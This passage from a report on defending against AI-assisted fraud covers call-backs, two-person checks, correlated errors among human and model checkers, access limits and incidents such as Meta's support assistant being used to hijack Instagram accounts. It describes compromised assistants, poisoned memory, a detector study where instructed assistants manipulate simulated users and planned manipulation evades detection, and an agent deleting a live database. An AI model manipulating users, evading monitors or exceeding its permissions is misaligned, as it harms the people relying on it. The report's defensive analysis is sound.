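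Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing as helpful and cite Buçinca and colleagues, but the forcing designs in that study did not raise overall accuracy, although they did improve decisions when the AI was wrong. That improvement may still be what matters to a company worried about fraud.

### Why nobody has tested a deceiver who adapts

Most of these trials imitated honest mistakes, which makes it easier to compare groups fairly. A fair comparison requires both groups to see the same wrong answers and a known right answer to score against. A deceiver who changed tactics in response to each aid would make the results much harder to interpret.

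A few trials came closer to an attack. Kim and colleagues produced false explanations that argued for the wrong answer by asking ChatGPT why it was correct. The emails in the hospital trial were designed to deceive. Li and colleagues tested their three warnings on people whose agent had actually been tampered with. In all of these trials, however, the researchers fixed the deception in advance and did not rewrite it after seeing which aid the user had.

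This matters because each aid relies on some feature of ordinary errors that a deceiver could remove.

| Aid | What it relies on | What the user might see in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Visible contradictions | The wrong answer conflicts with itself | A consistent false answer |
| Sources | The cited document is honest | A document that the attacker wrote |
| Uncertainty highlighting | The model is less certain when it is wrong | No highlighting, because the model is accurately repeating a false document |
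| Deciding first | The user knows something relevant | A false claim about something the user can't know |
| Failure descriptions | The system will fail where it failed before | A failure in a case with no warning |

The last column is inferred from how the aids work, and no trial has measured how much protection would remain against deliberate deception. A suitable experiment would let a team of attackers study the aid and revise their deception over several rounds, while a comparison group used an honest advisor with the same aid. Researchers could then count how much wrong advice people accepted and how much right advice they rejected. Without such a trial, a company can't assume that an aid that reduced accidental errors by a quarter would reduce fraud by nearly as much.

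### An airline and its chatbot

Organisations sometimes rely on a notice, or a correct page elsewhere on their site, to protect themselves as well as users. A 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, suggests that this protection is limited. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the airline's chatbot gave a customer misleading information. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible for the error, even though the correct information was available elsewhere on the same site.

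The case involved an ordinary error rather than an attack, and one tribunal's decision doesn't settle the law for other countries or for employees who rely on an internal assistant. Courts have been stricter with professionals who rely on AI themselves. Several have punished lawyers for filing citations invented by AI, treating them as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in the tool. A public database listed 1,434 court cases involving such citations by 14 May 2026, so wide publicity has not stopped lawyers from filing them.

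The Air Canada customer could have found the right answer by comparing the chatbot's reply with another page, but had no obvious reason to check. The tribunal held the airline, which had deployed the chatbot, liable for the loss that resulted from not checking.

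## Checks by a second person or through a second channel

The Air Canada customer had no reason to compare the chatbot's answer with another page. A company can require its staff to make such comparisons even when they have no doubts. Finance departments commonly use two such checks for changes to a supplier's bank details. Under two-person approval, a second employee must agree before the change takes effect. Under call-back confirmation, an employee phones the supplier on a number the company already holds.

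### Two people approve a change of bank details

Applied to the clerk's supplier record, two-person approval would work like this:

1. The clerk enters the new account number. The finance system stores it as a pending change and won't yet send money there.
2. The system passes the change to a second employee and does not accept the clerk's own approval.
3. The second employee examines the evidence for the change.
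4. If they approve, the new account becomes active. If they refuse, the old one stays.

The third step matters most because the procedure depends on the second employee reaching a judgment from something other than the first one's conclusion. The clerk's manager relied on the clerk's note, so the manager's signature added no independent check.

Commerce Bank, a US bank, advises companies to have two people approve every change to a vendor's account details and to confirm transfer requests by calling a known number. Two-person approval helps against a dishonest clerk or a stolen login, because one person can't complete the change alone. It is less reliable when the clerk has been misled, because whatever misled the clerk may also mislead the approver.

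### Calling the supplier back

In a call-back, the employee puts the change on hold and calls the supplier on a number from a record that predates the request. They ask for the person responsible for the supplier's payment instructions, compare that person's answer with the request, and write down whom they spoke to before releasing the change.

The procedure assumes that the fraudster controls neither the phone number nor the person who answers. JPMorgan describes four mistakes that undermine it.

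| What staff should do | Mistake | How the fraud succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Take the number from the company's own records | Use the number in the email | The fraudster answers and confirms the false details |
| Place the call themselves | Accept an incoming call from the "supplier" | The fraudster expects a call-back and phones first |
| Speak to the person responsible for the change | Speak to whoever answers | That employee checks with the finance chief by email, and a fraudster controls the mailbox |
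| Confirm that the call took place | Assume that it did | A junior employee skipped it, and the company dismisses its bank's alert |

Wells Fargo's *Understand business email compromise fraud* gives an example of the first mistake. Tom, who worked in accounts payable at one of the bank's clients, received an email about a vendor's new bank account. He was busy, so he called the number in the email, which wasn't independent of the request, and made the change. His team sent $620,000 the next day.

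Unlike most of the aids tested with AI advisors, a properly made call-back can work even when the clerk believes everything the assistant wrote, because the supplier can still deny the change. The clerk's belief matters only if it stops them from calling or affects how they ask the question.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share *m* of the errors they see. If their misses are unrelated, both miss *m*² of the errors. In general,

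*share both miss = m² + r·m(1 − m)*

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 when one checker's miss gives no clue to whether the other will miss the same error, and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. The formula is the ordinary definition of correlation, rearranged for two yes-or-no events. The variance of each checker's misses is *m*(1 − *m*), and *r* times that variance is the amount by which joint misses exceed *m*².

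With *m* at 0.2, the first checker misses 20 of every 100 errors.

| Correlation *r* | Share both miss | Of the 20 the first checker misses, the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 4 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

If two checkers each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are correlated at *r* = 0.5, the second checker misses 60% of the attacks the first one missed.

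Misses can be correlated even if the checkers never speak to each other. Suppose there are 100 false changes of bank details, of which 80 are slips such as swapped digits and 20 are good forgeries. Each checker misses 10% of the slips and 60% of the forgeries, or 20 changes in total. If they work separately, an average of 0.8 slips and 7.2 forgeries get past both. The joint miss rate is therefore 8%, instead of the 4% expected if misses were uncorrelated, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.25. A fraudster sends only forgeries, and 36% of those get past both checkers.

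*Independent Double Checks*, from the US-based Institute for Safe Medication Practices, makes a similar distinction between errors that arise within one person, such as a miscalculated dose, and errors that arise from the surroundings, such as a badly designed label. A second person rarely repeats the miscalculation but may well misread the same label. A forged invoice, which is designed to mislead, may well deceive a second person in the same way.

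### What makes two people miss the same error

Two approvers who look at the same screen are exposed to the same errors. If the screen shows the assistant's summary ("bank details verified, within policy"), both are relying on one reading of the documents, and *r* could be close to 1 for errors in that reading. Giving the second approver the invoice and email instead would expose a mistake the assistant made in reading them, but not a forged invoice that the assistant read correctly. To catch a forgery, the second approver needs evidence from outside the request, which they can get most simply by making the call-back.

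Deference also raises *r*. ISMP's list of common reasons for failed double-checks includes reluctance to question someone senior and too much trust in the colleague whose work is being checked. An approver who can see that a senior manager has already agreed may rely on that decision instead of checking the request. A company could hide the first decision until the second person has recorded theirs.

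Replacing one of the people with software doesn't guarantee that the checks are independent either, since Anthropic's testers caught very few of the dangerous commands that its automated reviewer missed.

### Two AI models that share errors

A company might have a second AI model check the first, perhaps one from a different maker. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how different such models are by comparing the answers of 71 models on one set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another set of about 12,000. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 33% and 13%.

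Models from the same company shared more errors, but models from different companies could also make the same ones. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared makers and designs. If a company upgrades both its assistant and its reviewer, it may therefore see fewer errors overall, but the reviewer may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

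These agreement rates show how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while *r* concerns how often they are wrong together. A safeguard can depend on both. Suppose a company asks two models the same four-option question and holds the payment if they disagree. Each model is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors were unrelated and they chose wrong answers at random, both would give the same wrong answer in 1.3% of cases (4% × ⅓). With an *r* of 0.5 and 60% agreement, they would do so in 7.2% (12% × 60%). If the question were only whether the bank details are valid, there would be one possible wrong answer, so with the same *r* the figure would be 12%.

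Adding more models has limits too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A payment system that stopped whenever any model disagreed, instead of following the majority, would let few shared errors through, but it would also stop a lot of good payments. Even this rule wouldn't catch the 1.6% of questions that every model got wrong. If each model had been wrong half the time and their errors had been unrelated, all 15 would have failed together on only about 0.003% of the questions.

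Both studies measured honest errors on exam-style questions. An attack could produce more overlap, because a doctored document can mislead every model that reads it.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades, usually by having two nurses verify a medicine before one of them gives it. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies of the practice, but only three were of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one measured only whether nurses followed the policy. The review found insufficient evidence that two checks were better than one.

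One reason is that the second check is rarely independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a study from an Australian children's hospital where policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses that researchers observed. Nurses made one for 1.0% of those doses, and the check was incomplete or missing for 6.5%. For the other 92.5% it was "primed", meaning one nurse gave the other information about what they should find. Observers counted about 72 errors per 100 doses with the double-check and 71 without it, using a broad definition that included departures from hospital policy.

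ISMP's example of priming is a nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" A clerk making a call-back can prime the supplier in the same way by asking, "You've moved to the account ending 4471, haven't you?" That question invites a busy person at the supplier to say yes. If the clerk asks which account the supplier uses, that person has to look it up.

Nurses have reasons for turning the check into a formality. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing children's wards, calls the process "performative at best". One nurse saw no need to repeat the whole check for an unchanged dose, since "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Checks were also incomplete in the simulation study *Opioid Room of Horrors*, where participants performed a median of one of the seven steps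 in a double-check.

These results don't show whether an independent check would help if people made it. A randomised simulation published in March 2026 partly answers that question. In it, 82 nurses looked for planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with a second nurse who checked separately. Nurses working alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs caught 77.7%.

Nurses working alone missed 33.7%, while pairs missed 22%. That is a real gain, but two unrelated checks should have missed only 11%. The pairs' miss rate corresponds to an *r* of about 0.5, even though the nurses had instructions to check separately.

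Some of that shortfall came from reduced effort. Early-career nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they went first in a pair. Pairs of these nurses caught 67.0% of errors, compared with 73.0% for nurses working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, each nurse must have missed more errors because a colleague was there, since even two checkers who miss exactly the same errors catch as many as one. Experienced nurses did clearly better in pairs, catching 82.5% of errors compared with 63.2% alone.

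ISMP is more optimistic about independent checks than the systematic review. It cites studies in which they caught 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. But those studies were of pharmacy work, and the results ISMP tabulates vary widely. In one, a second nurse caught 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that prompted the nurse to verify the patient's identity. For payments, this suggests telling the second person exactly what to compare with what, instead of asking them to "review the change".

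### Citibank's three approvers

In August 2020, Citibank meant to pass on about $7.8 million of interest to the lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company, but sent them nearly $900 million, most of it the bank's own money. The mistake happened without anyone attacking the bank or deceiving its staff.

The trial court found that a contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it and a Citibank manager gave final approval. To keep the loan's principal inside the bank, they had to fill in three fields in the loan software, but they filled in only one, which all three believed was enough. The software warned that funds would leave the bank but didn't show how much, and since the three intended to send out the interest, the warning looked normal.

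The bank carried out its check in full, but the three approvers shared a false belief about the software, so each read the entry the same way. If each had independently missed 20% of errors, fewer than 1% would have got past all three. A different kind of check, such as comparing the total about to leave the bank with the interest due, wouldn't have depended on anyone understanding the three fields.

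The lenders also trusted the bank's procedures. Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022) reports their argument that they had no reason to think a sophisticated bank would make such a big mistake. A judge ruled for them in February 2021, and an appeal court reversed the decision in September 2022. Citibank could identify the recipients and sue them, which a company that pays a fraudster often can't do.

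### A video call at Arup

The engineering company Arup lost about $25 million in early 2024 to criminals who used AI to impersonate people, not to corrupt an advisor. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a "confidential transaction" that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reports that he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside after a video call in which the officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes, computer-generated imitations of real people. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts.

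The call served as his check, and it was a good one in some ways because he moved from text to live video and saw several people he thought he knew. But the fraudsters had arranged the call. A second channel has to be one that the person making the request doesn't control, and switching to a different medium is not enough. A second approver on the same call would probably have been fooled too.

The employee discovered the scam when he raised the matter with the group's headquarters, according to the design magazine Dezeen. Using this second channel exposed the fraud at once, but the money had already gone. Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reports that all 15 transfers had taken place by the time police heard of the fraud on 29 January. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million, so even a rule requiring a call to headquarters for payments above $1 million would have applied. It isn't clear whether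 Arup had such a rule and the employee didn't follow it, or had no such rule. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes the transfer as "seemingly routine", which may be how it looked to the employee by the end of the call.

### When the assistant supplies the phone number

In a September 2024 alert about business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a known contact to redirect payments, the FBI advised people to confirm any requested change of account details through a second channel, two-factor authentication or both. This wording is loose enough that Tom and the Arup employee might both have thought they had followed it. Two-factor authentication is also the weaker option here, because it helps to establish who logged in to a system but doesn't show who owns a bank account.

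Older FBI guidance is more specific and tells people to look up the company's phone number themselves instead of using one provided by a potential scammer. Many employees now look things up by asking an AI advisor. A clerk who gets a supplier's number this way may believe they have followed the FBI's advice, even though the assistant may have taken the number from the suspicious email.

| Where the assistant gets the number | Who could have planted a false one | Who may answer |
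|---|---|---|
| The invoice or its covering email | The sender | The fraudster |
| A web page | Anyone whose page the assistant finds | The supplier or an impostor |
| The assistant's memory | Someone who has tampered with it | The fraudster |
| The supplier record | Anyone who can edit it, perhaps the assistant | The supplier, if nobody has changed the record |
| Nowhere (the model invents it) | Nobody | A stranger or no one |

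An invented number is the least dangerous of these, because the clerk can see that the call has failed. In the worst case, a compromised assistant both confirms the false account and supplies the fraudster's number. The call then fails to catch the fraud whenever the assistant's answer is false, so *r* is 1 and the call only makes the clerk more confident. This follows from how call-backs fail in ordinary fraud, but no trial has measured it.

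An attacker may not need to compromise the assistant. JPMorgan warns that criminals create fake websites and search results, and in Podqi's test, chatbots recommended fake shops they had found on the open web. JPMorgan therefore tells staff to take the phone number from a system of record. The clerk should open that record directly instead of asking the assistant to read it out, and should check that nobody has changed the number recently. The assistant should not place the call and report the result either, because the clerk would again be relying on the assistant for evidence that a check had taken place.

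### Two-person confirmation in the EU AI Act

European law will require a two-person check in one narrow field. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them. The people overseeing them must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, since even people who distrusted the chatbot in Lit and colleagues' experiment sometimes followed its advice.

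The article goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera to a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act allows an exception where this requirement is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, which are among the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

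"Separately" rules out a joint signature, but it doesn't require the two people to use different evidence. Two officers who each compare the same blurred image with the same suggested face are in much the same position as two approvers reading the same forged invoice. Under the Act's preamble, it could be enough for the system's logs to record the separate verifications automatically. Such a log can prove that two people entered a confirmation, but not that either of them examined the evidence. A stronger procedure would give one of them other evidence, such as where the suspect was at the time.

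Article 14 does not yet apply to these systems. It was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed it through Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and the Slovenian regulator AKOS. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, on the deal that preceded the amendment, lists biometrics among the uses it covers and gives 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in regulated products. An assistant that handles supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk, so the clerk's company would have to adopt a two-person rule voluntarily.

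### What these checks cost and why people waive them

A second check takes staff away from other work. In the Australian children's hospital, it took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. The researchers estimated that mandatory double-checks used about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital, at a cost of A$2.7 million a year. The expense is hard to justify because there was no visible reduction in errors.

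Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip the check or do it less thoroughly mainly when other work interferes. In one survey of 48 nurses, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said a second nurse wasn't available. Junior nurses were also reluctant to challenge senior ones. Fraudsters can create these conditions by claiming that a payment is urgent or, as at Arup, that it is confidential and was requested by someone senior.

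Diffused responsibility is harder to fix by adding staff. The clerk may take less care because a manager will also check the payment, while the manager assumes the clerk has already checked it. Each is behaving reasonably if the other does check. The results for the early-career nurses suggest that this can remove much of the benefit of a second check.

Leaving the check to people's judgment can work, but only if they can tell when something might be wrong. When double-checking was optional in the Australian hospital, nurses chose it for about a quarter of doses, and those doses had fewer errors (29 per 100, compared with 37). Nurses may have recognised when they needed help, although the doses they chose to check could also have differed in other ways. The accounts clerk, however, would have chosen not to call, because the assistant had just removed the doubt that would have prompted the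 call.

A compulsory check is easier to justify if it covers few cases. ISMP recommends double-checks only for selected high-risk tasks, because staff who must check everything don't have time to do it properly. The clerk handles about 300 invoices a week. If one in 100 comes with new bank details, a ten-minute call for each of those would take half an hour a week. A second person who spent one minute on every invoice would need five hours and would mostly see the same documents as the clerk.

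Delay matters less for these changes than on a ward, where a patient may be waiting in pain. A supplier can usually wait a day for a payment to a new account, or accept it in the old one. The request to waive the call will sometimes come from a real supplier with a real deadline, and a clerk who insists on calling will occasionally annoy a good customer or a director. Unless the company has said in advance that nobody will blame the clerk for that, the clerk will skip the call when someone important is in a hurry. Software that blocks the payment until someone records the call would relieve some of the pressure on the clerk, but a clerk who is sure the details are right can still record a call that never took place.

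## Access limits that hold when the user has been persuaded

A payment system that caps the first payment to a new account at £1,000 will stop a clerk from sending £48,000 there, even if an AI assistant has convinced the clerk to send it and the clerk has logged a phone call that never happened. Limits like this restrict what a person or program can do, so they work even when nobody notices the deception. They also block some honest work, and they depend on administrators whom an AI advisor might persuade too.

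### Least privilege and separation of duties

Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. The *Least Privilege* entry in NIST's catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, last revised August 2025), applies the principle to users and to "processes acting on behalf of users". At the clerk's company, that means limiting the clerk's access as well as the assistant's, since the clerk changed the account number.

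Separation of duties divides a sensitive task so that no person or program can complete it alone. According to NIST's *Separation of Duties*, this reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. For example, NIST says that staff who control access should not also run the audits.

A shared AI advisor undermines the assumption that fraud across separated duties requires collusion. If the clerk and the person who edits supplier records both consult the same compromised assistant, they can complete a fraud without either intending it. As with two-person approval, the second person needs evidence that doesn't come from the assistant.

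Governments now recommend both principles for AI agents. The most detailed advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. One of the five, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May.

The guidance describes a hypothetical procurement agent. To make the agent's work easier, an organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because these actions appear to come from a trusted agent. If the agent could only read contracts and draft messages, the attacker could still have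 seen information but could not have moved money.

To prevent this, the agencies recommend separate agents for planning, reading and acting. They also advise organisations to stop agents from changing their own permissions or writing to the logs that record their actions. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, since AI models make many of the same errors.

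The guidance is expert opinion and reports no measurements of how much any of these controls reduces losses. It advises organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", which would almost certainly exclude paying suppliers.

### Why cutting access can do more than preventing persuasion

Suppose that a customer-service employee can open 10,000 customer records. Each year there is a 4% chance that a compromised advisor persuades the employee to expose every record they can open. The expected loss is

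*chance of persuasion × records within reach = 0.04 × 10,000 = 400 records a year*

A training course that halved the chance of persuasion would halve the expected loss to 200 records. That would be an unusually good course, since the phishing training at UC San Diego Health lowered the average failure rate by only about an eighth. Cutting the employee's access to 100 records would reduce the expected loss a hundredfold, to 4 records, even if the employee were just as easy to persuade. It would also cut the worst possible loss, which training would not change, from 10,000 records to 100.

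The limit costs money because the employee sometimes needs a record outside it and has to request temporary access. Suppose each request takes 15 minutes of staff time at £20 an hour, or £5. The table compares four limits over a year of 220 working days. All the figures are invented, but a real company could estimate the number of requests from its access logs.

| Records within reach | Expected records exposed | Access requests | Cost of requests | Total cost if each exposed record costs £10 | Total cost if each costs £50 |
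|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 400 | 0 | £0 | £4,000 | £20,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 44 | £220 | £620 | £2,220 |
| 100 | 4 | 220 | £1,100 | £1,140 | £1,300 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 4,400 | £22,000 | £22,004 | £22,020 |

The hundredfold cut is the best choice when an exposed record costs £50. At £10 a record, a limit of 1,000 is better, because the tighter limit costs more in staff time than it saves in exposed records. A limit of 10 records is worse than no limit in both cases, since the employee would have to ask for access twenty times a day.

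The calculation assumes that the employee can expose at most 100 records in total. Many systems instead limit access by the day. If the employee could open 100 different records every day and the deception lasted 44 days, the loss could reach 4,400 records. A daily limit therefore also needs a longer-term limit, or someone who would notice 44 days of unusual activity.

### Spending caps and delays

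Spending caps have the same weakness if they apply to each payment separately. The Arup employee made 15 transfers, and a clerk who believes a new account is genuine will willingly pay £48,000 into it in instalments. A better cap would limit the total paid to a new account until the supplier confirms, through a contact already on file, that the first payment arrived. With a £1,000 cap, the clerk's company would have lost £1,000 and discovered the fraud when it asked the supplier about the payment.

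A delay before an irreversible step, such as a two-day freeze on new bank details, helps only if someone contacts the supplier in time. The payment system could automatically send notice of the change to every supplier contact that was on file before the request. The supplier could then object before the money left the company's account. Nobody at the company would have to doubt the assistant or remember to phone.

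The notice fails if the fraudster controls the supplier's mailbox or if the supplier ignores it, so it can't fully replace the call. The delay makes honest suppliers wait, and the company has to decide whether a director can waive it. If one can, a fraudster has a reason to impersonate or persuade a director.

### Expiring access, test environments and prohibitions

The six agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete and a fresh check before each privileged action. In one of their scenarios, a support agent keeps using permissions granted at startup, so an attacker who has compromised one of its components can use functions that should have required a new check each time.

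Expiry works well against stolen passwords and forgotten permissions, but less well against persuasion, because a persuaded user is usually doing the job the access was granted for. The clerk had a legitimate reason to edit the supplier's record that morning. If the access had expired, the clerk would have requested it again and given a truthful reason.

Isolated test environments offer stronger protection for work that people can try out first. An agent that deletes a database there destroys only a copy, whereas Replit's agent deleted a live one. The protection ends when someone moves the result into the live system, so that step needs its own check. A test environment also can't show whether a bank account belongs to a supplier, because a test payment to someone else's account would look the same as one to the supplier's.

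The bluntest limit is to forbid an action altogether. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend deny lists and constraints that agents can't override. A company might bar its assistant from ever changing bank details, and bar anyone from paying into an account on the day they add it. These rules are easy to enforce because software doesn't have to interpret what the user meant.

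However, a deny list blocks only the actions its writers anticipated. An allow list also blocks unanticipated actions because it refuses everything it doesn't name, but it blocks more legitimate work. It also needs maintenance. The agencies warn that an outdated list can give an agent access it should no longer have.

### Approving the real action

Companies can't forbid or cap every large action, so some will still depend on a person's approval. The agencies want people to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

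An agent's own summary of an action can misdescribe what will run, so the approver should instead see a description generated by the system that will carry out the action, from the same data that system will use. The approval should apply to that action alone, so that nobody can change the action after the person has agreed.

European payment law already works this way. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which has applied since September 2019, covers remote electronic payments:

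1. The payer sees the amount and the payee.
2. The payer's authentication produces a code specific to that amount and that payee.
3. The bank accepts the code only if it corresponds to the payment the payer agreed to.
4. If anyone changes the amount or the payee, the code becomes invalid.

Suppose that a clerk in the EU approves a payment of £480 to a stationery firm, and a compromised assistant then changes the amount to £48,000 or substitutes another account. The bank would reject the code. The clerk wouldn't have to notice the change, and it wouldn't matter what the assistant had written about the payment. (The regulation has exemptions, including one for some secure corporate payment systems, so not every company payment gets this protection.)

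The rule would not have prevented the original £48,000 payment, because that clerk meant to pay the account on the screen and the code would have been valid. Tying a code to the amount and payee ensures that the bank carries out the payer's decision, but it can't show that the decision was based on good evidence.

A payment system could supply some of that evidence from its own history. The approval screen might show that the company has never paid this account and that its last 36 payments to the supplier went to a different one. The assistant couldn't change those details without write access to the payment history. The manager would still have to read them, but she would at least have information that wasn't in the clerk's note.

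Payments suit this method because two or three facts describe them almost completely. Permission changes are harder to describe, but a confirmation prompt can show how many people will gain access to how many records, which might have made the Meta employee who exposed company data reconsider. Long scripts are harder still, because most users wouldn't understand one even if the prompt displayed it exactly. For such actions, a test environment or a narrow permission is a more realistic safeguard than a better prompt.

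Records that the agent can't alter also make its claims testable. The agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs and flagging any differences.

### Instagram accounts and Meta's support assistant

Sometimes an organisation has an AI system do the verification. In March 2026, Meta launched a support assistant on Facebook and Instagram to resolve account problems "from start to finish" (Meta, 2026). People who had lost access to an Instagram account could ask for a password reset, but the system had to establish that the account was theirs before granting one.

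Meta took more than six weeks to discover a breach in which outsiders reset the passwords of Instagram accounts they didn't own and logged in. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports, from Meta's filing with the attorney general of Maine, that the breach began on 17 April and that Meta discovered it on 31 May. Krebs on Security (2026), a news site run by a security journalist, reported that attackers put pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House's account and on that of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant.

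Meta told Maine that 20,225 people were potentially affected. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* explains that this is an upper limit, because some of the people who logged in after a reset may have been the real owners.

The attackers didn't need to deceive the account owners, who had no part in the conversation. Sources differ on whether they deceived the AI. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* treats the case as an example of the danger of handing support to a chatbot. Meta writes in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, that the AI tool "worked properly", and blames a bug in separate code, which did not properly check the requester's email address against the account.

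Both accounts could be right. The assistant may have accepted a request it should have refused, and the code that should have blocked the request may have let it through. Meta's explanation doesn't justify the overall design, but it helps show where the failure occurred. Nobody can predict everything strangers will write to a chatbot, so the decision to send a reset link should depend on a fixed rule that the conversation can't change. Meta apparently intended to have such a rule, but when it failed, the rest of the recovery process did not make up for it.

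Two-factor authentication was one limit that did hold. According to Meta's letter, an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on this protection. Krebs on Security reports that the attackers also told their followers the method failed on accounts that had it. The extra code goes to the owner's device, so persuading Meta's assistant was not enough to get it.

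Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the problem, cancelled the outstanding reset links, and made the affected users prove their identity again. A spokesman said the problem was fixed, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users said they had lost accounts the next day. In its letter, Meta says it will relaunch the tool after repairing the email check. The letter does not commit Meta to returning the decision to human reviewers, although victims had complained to 404 Media that they couldn't reach a person.

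Human review would not have fully solved the problem. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can also trick human support staff into giving away access. Before the assistant existed, recovering an account sometimes took weeks, which is presumably why Meta automated it. But a person might have questioned why a stranger was recovering the Obama White House's account. It would make sense for people to handle appeals and prominent accounts, under the same fixed rule as the assistant.

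### Software that looks for manipulative assistants

Another way to avoid relying on the user is to have software read the conversation and flag an assistant that seems manipulative. Pi, Becker and Bettison (2025) tested this with the language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*.

The models also played the users. Each simulated user had a short personality description and one of eight decisions to make, such as what to eat for lunch or whether to report misconduct at work. Four-fifths of the assistants tried to help, and the rest had instructions to steer the user towards a choice against the user's goals. A detector then summarised what each speaker seemed to want and judged whether the assistant was manipulative.

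Pi and colleagues first asked the detector for a yes or no, then for a score from 0 to 10, for which a threshold of 2 worked best. The totals below sum their results for the eight decisions.

| | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative assistants missed | 1,077 of 1,472 (73%) | 295 of 1,472 (20%) |
| Honest assistants flagged | 15 of 6,520 (0.2%) | 129 of 6,520 (2.0%) |

The score caught far more manipulation but raised more than eight times as many false alarms. Sensitivity (*d′*) also rose, from about 2.2 to 2.9, so the improvement didn't come only from flagging more readily. Pi and colleagues chose the threshold after seeing how it performed, so it might do somewhat worse on new conversations.

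The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where manipulative assistants should be much rarer than one in five. If one conversation in 1,000 involved a manipulative assistant, the detector would catch 80 of the 100 in 100,000 conversations but also flag about 1,980 honest assistants, so only about one alert in 26 would be real. A company that blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt a lot of honest work, and one that passed the alerts to its staff would soon run the risk that they get used to the alerts and ignore them.

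Simulated users are also a poor substitute for people. They accepted the manipulative advice in at most 36% of cases, and nobody knows whether people would have accepted it more or less often. Pi and colleagues reasonably chose simulation partly to avoid exposing people to harmful manipulation, but the 20% figure therefore measures how well models recognise manipulation that models wrote for other models.

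More skilful manipulation was also harder to detect. Assistants that planned their approach received lower manipulation scores than those that didn't, and the simulated users accepted their advice more often. After one further exchange, acceptance was 36% with planning and 6% without.

The detector would probably have missed the clerk's case anyway. It checks for signs of intent, such as flattery or attempts to cause anxiety, but the assistant's reply contained only a short false statement about bank details. If the assistant was repeating a planted memory entry, its apparent aim was to answer the question. A detector given only the conversation has no more evidence about who owns the account than the clerk had.

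### Where access limits fail

Least privilege limits people to the access they need for their work, so it can't prevent the harm they do by following bad advice within that work. Someone at a company has to be able to change a supplier's bank details, just as a doctor has to be able to prescribe and a manager has to be able to hire. A compromised advisor that persuades any of them to make the wrong choice needs no extra access. Caps and delays can reduce harm that depends on an amount or takes time to complete, such as a fraudulent payment, but they offer little protection against a single wrong prescription.

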